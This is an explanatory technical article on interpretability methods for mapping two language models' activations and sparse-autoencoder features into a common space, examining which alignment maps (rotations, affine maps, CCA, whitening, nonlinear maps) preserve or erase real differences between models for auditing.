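# Does aligning models' features in a common space preserve or erase the differences between them?

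## What is aligned, and what counts as a difference between models

Feature alignment is a way of comparing what two neural networks have learned. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records the numbers each one computes internally, and fits a function that maps one network's numbers into the other's coordinate system, or maps both into a third. Alignment here does not mean making AI systems follow human values. Most of the work concerns language models, and it belongs to interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation.

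### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to those numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and say it has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is this list at a given layer for a given input. A list of $d$ numbers is also an arrow in a $d$-dimensional space, so an activation has a length and a direction.

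A single number in the list seldom corresponds to a property a person could name, but a direction in activation space often does. A feature is a direction that represents a recognisable property of the input or of the coming output, such as the text being in French or the next word being a surname.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary:

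$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

The activation is $h$ and the rebuilt version is $\hat{h}$. The vector $z$ has one number for each dictionary entry, or latent, and nearly all of them are zero. Each latent's column in $W_{dec}$ is its decoder vector, the direction it adds to $\hat{h}$ when active. Training reduces the squared error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$, and either penalises active latents or keeps only the $k$ largest. For example, *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time, for activations of at most 2,048 numbers.

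A latent is an estimate of a feature, although the literature often uses the two words interchangeably. Ognev and colleagues found the word "United" split across two latents, so a count of latents overstates the number of concepts.

To compare two directions, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, regardless of their length. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, two random directions nearly always score close to 0, so even a moderate score can be well above chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) count two latents as the same feature if they score at least 0.7.

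### Why the numbers do not line up

Two models' activations on the same sentence often can't be compared by subtracting one from the other. Of the four models in the *SharedSAE* experiments, three have activations of 2,048 numbers and the fourth, Gemma-3, has 1,152. Their typical activation norms differ by three orders of magnitude. The models also split text into different tokens, so the experimenters first had to cut it into stretches that end at the same point in all four.

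Equal widths would not rescue the method, because the axes are arbitrary. Write the activation as a row vector $h$, and suppose the next layer reads it by multiplying with a weight matrix $W$. Now rotate every activation by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning one with $QQ^\top = I$, and replace $W$ by $Q^\top W$. The next layer receives

$$(hQ)(Q^\top W) = hW,$$

exactly what it received before. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) works this through for a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, and confirms it numerically to about $10^{-14}$. The outputs are the same for every input, while practically every number inside has changed. Take a two-number activation (3, 4) and give the space a quarter turn, and it becomes (−4, 3). The cosine similarity of the two is zero. That is the score one would expect from unrelated vectors, and it comes from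 two models that do the same thing.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied random rotations into all the weights of a 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation step they had changed to treat all axes alike. The model's test loss of about 3.02 nats changed only slightly, much less than it changes when one retrains the model from a different random start. Yet ordinary training still made some axes stand out. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, and the suspected cause is Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights. So a coordinate can stand out even when the model's function doesn't depend on it.

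Without normalisation, a model's later weights can compensate for any invertible linear change to its activations, including stretching and shearing. But real models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer uses it. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show that the layers can then compensate only for rotations and reflections, with one overall change of scale (and, in one common variant, a harmless shift). What the model computes therefore fixes the angles between directions inside it, and a comparison that discards those angles loses real information about the model. This result applies to each model separately and does not guarantee that two independently trained models differ only by a rotation.

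### Two purposes that pull apart

One reason to align models is to reuse work from one model on another. Labelling the latents of a dictionary takes a lot of work, and without a map between models, someone has to do it again for each new one. The same goes for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property off the activations, and for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) transferred a classifier for film reviews from one model to another through their shared vocabulary. In 30% of cases it reached 70% accuracy with no further training. Murphy and Brostow took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a text-only model and rotated it into a model that also processes images, which then answered "elephant" when shown a photo of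 a dog.

The other reason is to find out what is new in a model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to reviewing a software update, where programmers read only the lines of code that changed. An auditor would similarly like to examine only what changed in a new model.

These purposes call for different maps. For reuse, the more features a map matches, the better. An auditor is looking for the features that don't match, so a map that hides them is no use for an audit. Anthropic illustrates this with a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". That translation is good enough for a tourist, but an editor checking the French edition for new entries would miss this one.

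*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) put five models into one space using only rotations. At the final layer, an activation from one model could be matched to its counterpart in another with an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.93. The method did not carry over to mathematical notation or work in the middle layers. Someone who wants to reuse labels only needs to know where the method fails, but someone looking for differences between the models also needs to know why. The models may represent mathematics differently, or the map may just have been bad there, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

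### Five kinds of difference

Alignment is meant to remove differences of coordinates, where models represent the same content along different axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small public model, each trained from its own random start. An SAE trained on one copy failed on the others, and in most layers it reconstructed their activations worse than a constant guess would have. With one rotation fitted to each pair of copies, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance.

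Two models differ in geometry when they have the same concepts but at different distances from each other or at different strengths. For example, the directions for "doctor" and "nurse" might be nearly parallel in one model and well apart in another. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that adding a second language in bilingual training shifted the positions of English concepts along a contrast. The shift remained after the models were aligned separately at each of 12 layers, and it was largest in the middle of the network. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares a base model with a version further trained on human preferences. It sorts their shared features into preserved, amplified, attenuated and redirected, based on the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors and the angle between them.

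Two models differ in content when one represents something the other does not, which is the difference most people have in mind. Anthropic reports a feature for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and no counterpart in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In any such comparison, "no counterpart" means that the method did not find one.

Models can also differ in how they use a feature they share. Two models may both have a feature for requests for song lyrics, but it may lead to a refusal in one and to lyrics in the other. Ognev and colleagues scored the labels of shared latents in four models. Scores for how well a label fits the inputs correlated at about 0.9 between models, while scores for how well it fits the latent's effect on the output correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. Some of that gap may be noise, since the effect scores were low even for ordinary single-model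 dictionaries. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found a similar split across whole layers. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its models averaged 0.875 in the layers before an answer takes shape and 0.274 in the layers after. The first figure is suspect because untrained random networks scored 0.864 on the same scale. The paper also cites stronger support, a proof by Braun and colleagues that similarity of representation and similarity of function can be entirely unrelated.

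Models can also differ in how they use a feature. A map fitted to one layer's activations contains no information about what later layers do with those activations, so the fit can be perfect however much the models differ in use. Only an intervention such as steering can reveal such a difference.

The last kind is frequency, where the same feature fires on different inputs. A feature for legal language might respond to contracts in both models but to website terms of service in only one. When Ognev and colleagues listed the fifty places in a text collection where each shared latent was most active, the four models typically had about 31 of the fifty in common. Small samples can easily produce false differences of this kind. Of the latents that only one model seemed to use in a sample of 20,000 tokens, 22% still looked that way at 100,000, 36% turned out to be shared, and the rest had become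 too rare to classify.

The boundaries between these kinds of difference are not sharp. If a feature fires less and less often in one model, the difference in frequency eventually becomes a difference of content. Still, sorting differences into kinds makes it possible to ask the main question properly. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe the standard set-up. Two models' activations for the same $n$ inputs form two tables, one with $d_1$ columns and one with $d_2$, and the question is whether the tables hold similar information "up to admissible transformations". The answer depends on which transformations are admitted, because admitting one means ignoring a kind of difference.

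Suppose models A and B differ in exactly one of the five ways, and we fit a map $T$ on shared inputs $x$ so that $T(h_A(x)) \approx h_B(x)$. Whether the difference remains visible depends on which transformations $T$ allows. If one feature is three times as strong in B, a rotation leaves a visible mismatch, while a map that can stretch will multiply A's feature by three and remove the mismatch. A map that is too rigid, or fitted on too little data, also leaves a residual, the part of B's activations it fails to reproduce. That residual can look like a difference between the models even when it comes only from a defect in the map.

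### When a difference is genuine

Any two trained models differ in almost every number, so we need a standard for which differences are genuine. One standard is seed variation, the difference between models trained by the same recipe from different random starts. By this standard, a difference is genuine if it exceeds seed variation.

Copies of one model trained from different seeds can differ surprisingly much. In the Pythia experiment, McCann also checked whether latents fired on the same tokens in different copies. After the rotation, the average correlation was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, even though each comparison used the same dictionary for both copies. A correlation of 0.3 between two companies' models would therefore not show any difference beyond what a change of seed can produce.

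The features an SAE finds also depend on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from the same model, Llama 3 8B, varying only the random seed. With 131,000 latents, only 30% of the features were shared. The other 70% can't be counted as differences between models, because there was only one model. Gerasimov and colleagues found more overlap when they trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on a layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The models and dictionary sizes differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. The GPT-2 study also found that the latents which rarely reappear matter little individually. Deleting them barely changed the model's predictions, even with four times as many deleted as in the comparison group of stable latents.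 As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that the SAEs were often dividing the same region into different latents.

The other standard is behavioural effect. When Anthropic suppressed the Communist Party feature in Qwen, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. Amplifying the feature produced strongly pro-government statements. In Llama, amplifying a feature for American exceptionalism led to assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. This is evidence that the feature can produce the behaviour, but rather weak evidence that the model normally relies on it.

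A difference can pass one standard and fail the other. Two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds may answer a particular prompt differently, which matters to the user but isn't evidence about the recipe. A shift in geometry may exceed seed variation without changing any output. The seed comparison is needed to show what a training choice did to a model, while the behavioural test is needed to show that a new model will behave worse than the old one. In practice, the choice often depends on cost, since few developers train a large model several times just to measure seed variation.

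## Choosing the map: what each kind keeps and removes

Researchers can only test differences that remain visible after mapping, so the choice of map comes before any comparison with other seeds or any steering. Maps range from rigid ones, which remove few differences but may fit badly, to flexible ones, which often fit well because they remove some differences.

In a simple example, model A gives each input two numbers, one for topic and one for tone, and places four inputs at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Model B has the same two features, but tone is one fifth as strong and the axes are rotated 90 degrees from A's, so the input at (1, 1) in A is at (−0.2, 1) in B. A good comparison should report the weaker tone because it is a difference in geometry, whereas the rotation is a meaningless difference in coordinates. Before alignment, the cosine similarity between the two models'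 activations is 0.55 for two inputs and −0.55 for the other two, so it averages zero.

### Centring, rotation and overall scale

Nearly every method begins with centring, which subtracts each model's average activation from all its activations. This preserves the distances between inputs but removes whatever is constant across the sample. The removal is usually harmless, but if a new model had a feature switched on at the same strength for every input, centring would delete it, so it's worth comparing the two averages separately.

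The next step is to turn one model's axes onto the other's. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be the tables of centred activations, with one row per input. The standard method, orthogonal Procrustes, looks for the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings B's table closest to A's:

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \|X_B R - X_A\|_F^2 = \|X_A\|_F^2 + \|X_B\|_F^2 - 2\max_{R^\top R = I}\mathrm{tr}(R^\top X_B^\top X_A)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries in a table. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so only the last term depends on $R$. The best map comes from the singular value decomposition $X_B^\top X_A = U\Sigma V^\top$, which splits the matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation. That map is $R = UV^\top$, and the trace then equals the sum of the singular values, which are the stretch factors in $\Sigma$.

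In the example, the squared lengths add up to 8 in A and 4.16 in B, and the singular values are 4 and 0.8, which sum to 4.8. The remaining error is 8 + 4.16 − 2 × 4.8 = 2.56, or 32% of A's squared length. The mean cosine rises to 0.83. The rotation has completely removed the turn in the axes, but the weak tone is still visible.

*Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) gives the usual argument for using nothing more flexible than an orthogonal map. Such a map preserves every distance and angle between inputs, whereas a general linear map can remove differences in scale and change the shape of the data. Of the five kinds of difference, an orthogonal map can remove only differences in coordinates.

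Most researchers also allow one overall scale factor, since typical activation lengths can differ between models by orders of magnitude. In the example, the best factor is 1.15, which lowers the unexplained share from 32% to 31% and leaves the cosine at 0.83, because cosines don't depend on length. Scaling also makes the unexplained share the same whichever model is in the denominator. With rotation alone, the same error of 2.56 is 32% of A's squared length but 62% of B's.

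### Affine maps, whitening and canonical correlation

Affine regression is not restricted to rotations. It uses whichever matrix $W$ and shift $b$ minimise $\|X_B W + \mathbf{1}b^\top - X_A\|_F^2$. For centred data the shift is zero, and the solution is $W = (X_B^\top X_B)^{-1}X_B^\top X_A$ if the inverse exists. The map can stretch, merge or delete directions. In the example it turns B's axes back and multiplies tone by five. The fit is perfect, so someone who looked only at the error would conclude that the models were the same. The factor of five survives in $W$, whose singular values are 5 and 1, whereas a rotation's are all 1, so the fitted matrix is worth inspecting as well as the error.

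An affine map can also remove some differences in how often features fire. Suppose a legal-language feature fires on contracts and website terms in A but only on contracts in B. If B has a separate feature for website terms, the map can add B's two features to reproduce A's.

Now suppose B has a topic feature but no tone feature. An affine map from A to B fits perfectly by deleting tone. An affine map from B to A recovers topic but cannot predict tone, so half of A's squared length stays unexplained. The difference in content shows up only in the map from B to A, so a researcher has to fit maps in both directions.

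| Share left unexplained | Weak tone, B to A | Weak tone, A to B | No tone in B, B to A | No tone in B, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 32% | 62% | 50% | 100% |
| Rotation and overall scale | 31% | 31% | 50% | 50% |
| Affine map | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Whitening removes stretch before any fitting by rescaling each model separately so that every direction has the same variance. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula $\hat{X} = X\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $X$ is the centred table and $\Sigma$ is now its covariance matrix. After whitening, the four inputs lie on the same square in A and B, and a rotation matches them exactly.

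Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, looks for pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the activations correlate most strongly. *SOTAlign* (2026) sets out how this reduces to an orthogonal Procrustes problem. One whitens both models and takes the singular values of

$$\Sigma_A^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{AB}\,\Sigma_B^{-1/2},$$

where $\Sigma_{AB}$ holds the covariances between the two models. These singular values are the correlations. They stay the same under any invertible linear change to either model, so with weak tone both are 1. If B lacks tone, CCA finds only one pair of directions, and its correlation is also 1. An average over the pairs it found would be perfect although a whole feature is missing.

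Whitening can still be useful, because a few directions usually hold most of the variance in a model's activations, and raw scores mostly reflect those few. Shang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy representation that contains no information about one of two concepts. A score for how well the two concepts jointly account for the activations fell from 0.991 on the raw numbers to 0.564 after whitening. But whitening amplifies noise in the weak directions as much as it amplifies signal. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, warn that many noisy dimensions can produce spuriously high correlations in CCA, so they keep only the directions of highest variance before applying it. Running a comparison both with and without whitening takes little extra work. In the example, whitening raises the cosine from 0.83 to 1, which shows that the models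 differ in strength and not in content.

Two training runs of the same model seem to differ mostly in their axes. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) aligned two runs of Pythia-160M and measured the average error relative to the diameter of the activation space. Matching the coordinates one to one left an error of 0.219, a rotation with a scale factor left 0.150, and an unrestricted linear map left 0.131. For two runs of ResNet-18, an image classifier, the errors were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. In both cases, the rotation achieved about four fifths of the linear map's improvement over one-to-one matching, so the linear map's extra freedom adds little when the models share an architecture and training procedure.

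### Nonlinear maps

A nonlinear map can bend the space, and unless its complexity is limited, a good fit is almost no evidence that two models are similar. If model A gives every input a different activation, then for any model B, some function maps each of A's activations to B's activation for the same input. The existence of a perfect map therefore shows only that A keeps its inputs distinct.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a related result for a common interpretability method, which tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm by learning a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. If the map is unrestricted, then under mild conditions any algorithm matches any network perfectly. In the experiments, even randomly initialised networks scored close to perfect. The learned maps also worked on unseen test data, so the usual check for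 overfitting did not reveal the problem.

A nonlinear map can therefore remove differences in geometry and frequency. It can also remove differences in content wherever one model's feature can be computed from the other model's activations. The paper recommends restricting the map to linear functions when there is reason to believe the features of interest are linear, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case.

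### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

One can also compare models without fitting a map. One picks a set of anchor inputs, runs them through both models and describes every other input by its similarity to each anchor. These descriptions, called relative representations, have one number per anchor, so the models' widths don't matter. In *Feature Alignment*, a guide to the ncut-pytorch software package, 100 activations of width 768 and 100 of width 1,024 each become a 100-by-100 table. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) lists relative representations among the alternatives to its own method, which rotates five models into one space.

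With the example's four inputs as anchors and cosine as the similarity, the first input is represented as (1, 0, 0, −1) in A and (1, 0.92, −0.92, −1) in B. The turned axes no longer affect the representation, but B's weak tone is still obvious because two inputs that share a topic are nearly the same in B whatever their tone. Cosine similarity also discards the length of each activation, so this method ignores coordinates and scale and keeps the angles.

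The table compares inputs rather than features, so it can show that two inputs have moved closer together, but not which direction shrank. The choice of anchors also matters, because a feature at right angles to every anchor can affect the description only through the length of the activation.

### Cutting both models to a common width

Orthogonal Procrustes needs tables of equal width, which different models rarely produce. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, add columns of zeros to the narrower table. More often, researchers reduce both tables to the same width with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of highest variance and drops the rest.

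Variance is a poor guide to what matters in a comparison. If we cut model B to one dimension, we keep 96% of its variance but lose tone entirely. A feature that fires rarely or weakly can disappear in the same way before alignment starts.

Cutting dimensions with PCA also makes models look more alike. Shang and colleagues compared 44 vision and language models at 500, 100 and 20 dimensions. From 500 dimensions to 20, the average cosine between aligned activations for the same input rose from 0.36 to 0.53 between language models and from 0.31 to 0.50 between vision models. The directions that PCA dropped were apparently the ones where the models' activations matched least. Reports of similarity after PCA should therefore state the number of dimensions, and a comparison that aims to find differences should keep as many as the data allow.

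### Too few inputs

A full linear map between two models of width 2,048 has about 4.2 million free parameters. If there are fewer inputs than dimensions, and model B's activations on those inputs are linearly independent, the equation $X_B W = X_A$ has an exact solution no matter what $X_A$ contains, even random numbers. Adding inputs reduces this overfitting, but slowly. When the two sets of activations are unrelated, regression on $n$ inputs and $d$ dimensions still appears to explain about $d/(n-1)$ of the variance, which is about half with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 inputs.

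Rotations have fewer free parameters and can't stretch anything, but they also overfit. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other, so any two small sets of random vectors of equal length have almost the same shape, and a rotation can map one onto the other almost perfectly.

The remedy is to fit the map on some inputs and score it on others. Every fitted step, including PCA, must use only the first set. Gabriel and colleagues initially ran PCA on all their inputs before separating out the test inputs, which raised their accuracy by 0.007 to 0.019 until they corrected it. Shang and colleagues fitted PCA, whitening and rotation on 10,000 inputs, a comfortable number for at most 500 dimensions, and tested on another 10,000. When data are scarce, a poor score on held-out inputs may just mean that the map was badly estimated.

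### What held-out inputs cannot catch

Testing on held-out inputs reveals when a map overfits noise, but not when it fits because it removed a genuine difference, since it will remove the same difference on new inputs. For example, the affine map that multiplies tone by five does so for every input.

Shang and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation. They generated pairs of whitened 64-dimensional representations with a known correlation and fitted four kinds of map on 50,000 points. They then scored the maps on held-out points by comparing the directions from one input to another. Across correlations from 0.1 to 0.9, the rotation was off by only −0.004 on average.

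| True correlation | Rotation | Rotation and overall scale | Separate scale per dimension | Full linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.361 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.553 | 0.588 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.907 |

The full linear map turns a correlation of 0.1 into 0.151, and its error is largest in the range where many comparisons of real models fall. Overfitting can't explain much of this error, because there are so many points for 64 dimensions. More likely, the flexible maps shrink the directions on which the two representations disagree, so the cosine mainly reflects those on which they agree. The set-up favours the rotation, though, because whitened data have no real stretch for a linear map to correct. If two models did differ by a stretch that one wanted to ignore, a rotation would give too low a similarity.

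Real networks show the same tendency. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used a linear map to fit each of twenty vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three images is the odd one out. They then used one model to generate artificial judgments, refitted all twenty from scratch and checked which best predicted the held-out judgments. The model that had generated the judgments came first less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgments to fit. That is far above chance (5%), but poor for a test in which the right answer was among the candidates. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to how the linear map had changed each model's geometry.

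Wu and colleagues measured how well different methods separate families of vision models, such as convolutional networks and transformers. They used d-prime, which is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity across families, divided by the typical spread. For 35 models, d-prime was 2.02 with a free linear map, 3.03 with a rotation and 3.59 with a soft one-to-one matching of units. Comparing tables of distances between inputs, which uses no map, separated the families best, with a d-prime of 3.95.

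A linear map separates model families less well than a rotation does, but this is a weakness only if the families differ in what they represent, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge they assumed. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found the same pattern and leaves open whether the linear measures are weak or the families have converged on the same linearly readable information. If they have converged, the linear map is right to show them as similar in content, while the differences the rotation detects are real differences in geometry.

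### Rotating several models towards their average

With five models, pairwise alignment takes twenty maps, one for each ordered pair. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Way Representation Alignment*, point out that such maps are often inconsistent, because going from A to C through B can give a different result from going directly. Generalized Procrustes analysis, which the statistician J. C. Gower described in 1975, uses one rotation $R_m$ per model and a common target $G$:

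$$\min\ \sum_{m}\ \|G - X_m R_m\|_F^2 \quad \text{over } G \text{ and all orthogonal } R_m$$

The algorithm sets $G$ to the average of the rotated tables, solves the ordinary Procrustes problem to rotate each model's table towards $G$, and repeats both steps until the error stops falling. No model serves as the reference. Translating from A to C means applying A's rotation into the common space and then C's rotation in reverse, so translating directly gives the same result as going through other models.

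Because the maps are rotations, each model keeps its own geometry, but this makes matching inputs across models less accurate. Achara and colleagues embedded translated sentences in ten languages, with a separate model for each, and tried to find a sentence's translation by its position in the common space. Generalized Procrustes succeeded 43.3% of the time, and an extension of CCA to many models succeeded 48.7% of the time. The best result, 50.3%, came from following the rotations with a small nonlinear correction that pulls each activation towards the average direction for its input.

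That correction is unsuitable for finding differences between models because it pulls every model towards the consensus. It also changes more than the coordinates. In a separate test that grouped user requests by intent, the clustering score was 0.198 both before alignment and after the rotations, as it should be when only the axes move, but 0.300 after the correction. Achara and colleagues also found that the average becomes unreliable when the models have little in common, and they recommend plain rotations in that case.

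Even plain rotations can misplace a difference, because least squares penalises one large error more than many small ones. Suppose two models agree on nine inputs out of ten, and the second model has moved the tenth by 5 units. Centring shifts the second model's average by 0.5, which reduces the total squared error from 25 to 22.5. But the nine unchanged inputs now each appear to differ by 0.5, and the tenth appears to differ by only 4.5. Rotation has a similar effect when it turns the whole space slightly to fit one displaced group. Biologists, who use the same method to compare the shapes of bones, call this the Pinocchio effect, after a face that differs from another only in the nose.

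With several models, the error also spreads across them. If one of five models has moved an input by 5 units, the average for that input moves by 1, so each of the four unchanged models appears to deviate by 1. An auditor could conclude that every model is slightly unusual.

Resistant fitting reduces the problem by basing the map on the majority of points. One version minimises the sum of the distances instead of the sum of their squares. In the ten-input example, this sum is 5 if the nine unchanged inputs stay in place and 9 × 0.5 + 4.5 = 9 for the least-squares solution, so the resistant fit assigns the whole difference to the input that changed. If one already suspects which inputs differ, a simpler option is to fit the map without them and then apply it to them.

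### The five-architecture study

Gabriel and colleagues tested generalized Procrustes on five small language models with one to two billion parameters. Four were transformers, and the fifth was Mamba, which processes text by a different mechanism. The researchers wrote two sets of 200 short texts in ten categories, averaged each model's activations over the tokens of a text, and reduced the results to 100 dimensions. To score the map, they took one model's activations for a held-out text and checked whether the nearest neighbour among 32 texts in another model was the same text, which would happen by chance at a rate of 0.03.

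At the last layer, the common space reached an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.93, while separate linear maps between each pair of models reached 0.82 to 0.85. The separate maps are more flexible and probably overfit, since each had up to 4.2 million parameters and only 128 training texts.

In the middle layers the order reversed, with the linear maps scoring 0.56 to 0.67 and the rotations only 0.26 to 0.40. The linear maps had just as little data there, so their lead suggests that the models share information in the middle layers but arrange it differently, and that the linear maps removed this geometric difference. The rotations may also have scored lower because two directions held 98 to 99.8% of the variance in the middle layers of the four transformers, and a least-squares rotation mostly aligns those two and does little to align the rest.

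The study also shows that refitting a map with the kinds of text it handles poorly can help tell a bad map from a real difference between models. The researchers first fitted the space without source code or non-English text, and it worked poorly on both. Adding such texts to the fit raised held-out accuracy on them from 0.45 to 0.84 and lowered accuracy on the other categories by only 0.02, so most of the failure was a defect of the map.

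Accuracy on mathematical expressions was 0.30, compared with 0.10 for chance. It was 0.81 on ordinary prose full of numbers and 0.24 on text dense with symbols, so the problem was the notation rather than the numbers. The paper does not report refitting the map with mathematical notation included, and each of these tests had only ten items, so it remains unclear whether the models represent such notation differently.

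### When equal outputs guarantee a linear match

There is a mathematical reason to expect a linear map to work at the last layer. Roeder and colleagues consider models that assign probabilities to outputs by

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))},$$

where $f(x)$ is the last activation for input $x$, written as a column, and $g(y)$ is the model's output vector for token $y$. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form.

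Take two such models, $(f, g)$ and $(f', g')$, of the same width and with identical probabilities for every input. In the ratio of the probabilities of two tokens, $y_1$ and $y_0$, the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms gives

$$(g(y_1)-g(y_0))^\top f(x) = (g'(y_1)-g'(y_0))^\top f'(x).$$

We can take as many token pairs as the activation has dimensions and put the differences into the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$ for every input. If both matrices are invertible, $f(x) = A f'(x)$ with $A = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top$, so the same linear map connects the two models on every input. The invertibility condition, known as the diversity condition, requires more tokens than dimensions, which language models easily have.

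If two models satisfy these conditions and make identical predictions, their last layers can't differ in content. So if a well-estimated linear map between those layers leaves something unexplained, the models' predictions must differ somewhere. The theorem still allows differences in geometry, because one model can stretch a direction in its activations and shrink it by the same factor in its output vectors without changing any prediction. Only a linear weight matrix follows this layer, so no later normalisation prevents such a stretch.

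The guarantee requires the models' predictions to be exactly equal, and it can fail even when they are very close. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close but whose activations no linear map can match. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In one series of examples, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the mean correlation under CCA stayed around 0.001. This can happen because KL divergence gives almost no weight to very unlikely outputs, although those outputs also constrain the geometry of the activations.

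Something similar happened in ordinary training. Two image classifiers with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 both placed trucks next to automobiles, but the trucks' other neighbor was ships in one model and horses in the other. The mean correlation between the models was only 0.55. Their last layers had just two dimensions, which left little room to arrange ten classes, and wider networks agreed more in the paper's synthetic tests.

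A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), proves that close logits do guarantee nearly linearly related activations. Logits are the raw scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$ before the model turns them into probabilities. The experiments used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. On a synthetic task, every student matched the teacher's accuracy of 0.999, but the mean correlation with the teacher was only 0.58 for students trained on the KL divergence, compared with 0.999 for those trained on logits. On a set of bird images, linear classifiers could hardly recover the teacher's human-readable attributes, such as crest colour, from the KL-trained students. Two models can therefore agree on nearly every answer and still differ in the features an auditor would look for.

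Earlier layers fall outside the original theorem. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layer was much more strongly correlated across models than three earlier ones. Nelson and colleagues have since proved a weaker result for middle layers. If two models' outputs match, their middle layers match up to a rotation and a shift, with an error that is zero when the later layers preserve all distances and grows as they distort them. Nelson and colleagues concede that this distortion is hard to measure in practice, so the result is a reason to try a rotation first, but it doesn't guarantee a good fit.

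A different version of the theorem covers models of different widths. *All or None* (2024) shows that two next-token predictors with equal outputs agree up to a linear map only on certain subspaces, whose dimension can't exceed the width of the smaller model. The guarantee doesn't apply outside those subspaces, where a larger model may have many directions with no counterpart in the smaller one.

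## Reading cosine similarity between aligned features

Researchers usually summarize an aligned comparison with a cosine similarity. The meaning of that number depends on which vectors they compared, how they paired them, and what unrelated vectors would have scored, so a figure like 0.9 doesn't by itself show that the two models are nearly the same.

Cosine similarity can make two latents seem more alike than they are. If two vectors have a cosine of $c$, a share $1-c^2$ of each one's squared length is orthogonal to the other. That share is 19% at a cosine of 0.9, and 51% at 0.7, a common cut-off for calling two latents the same feature.

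### Three cosines with different meanings

Let $R$ be the rotation that carries model A's activations into model B's space, usually fitted by orthogonal Procrustes, and let $d^A_i$ and $d^B_j$ be the decoder vectors of a latent in each model's dictionary. The decoder cosine is

$$\cos(d^A_i R,\; d^B_j).$$

Cosine similarity compares the directions that two latents add to the activation. If both dictionaries come from the same model, their vectors already share a space and the map $R$ is not needed. The measure is popular because it needs only the dictionaries' weights and the map, but it does not measure when a latent fires or what later layers do with it.

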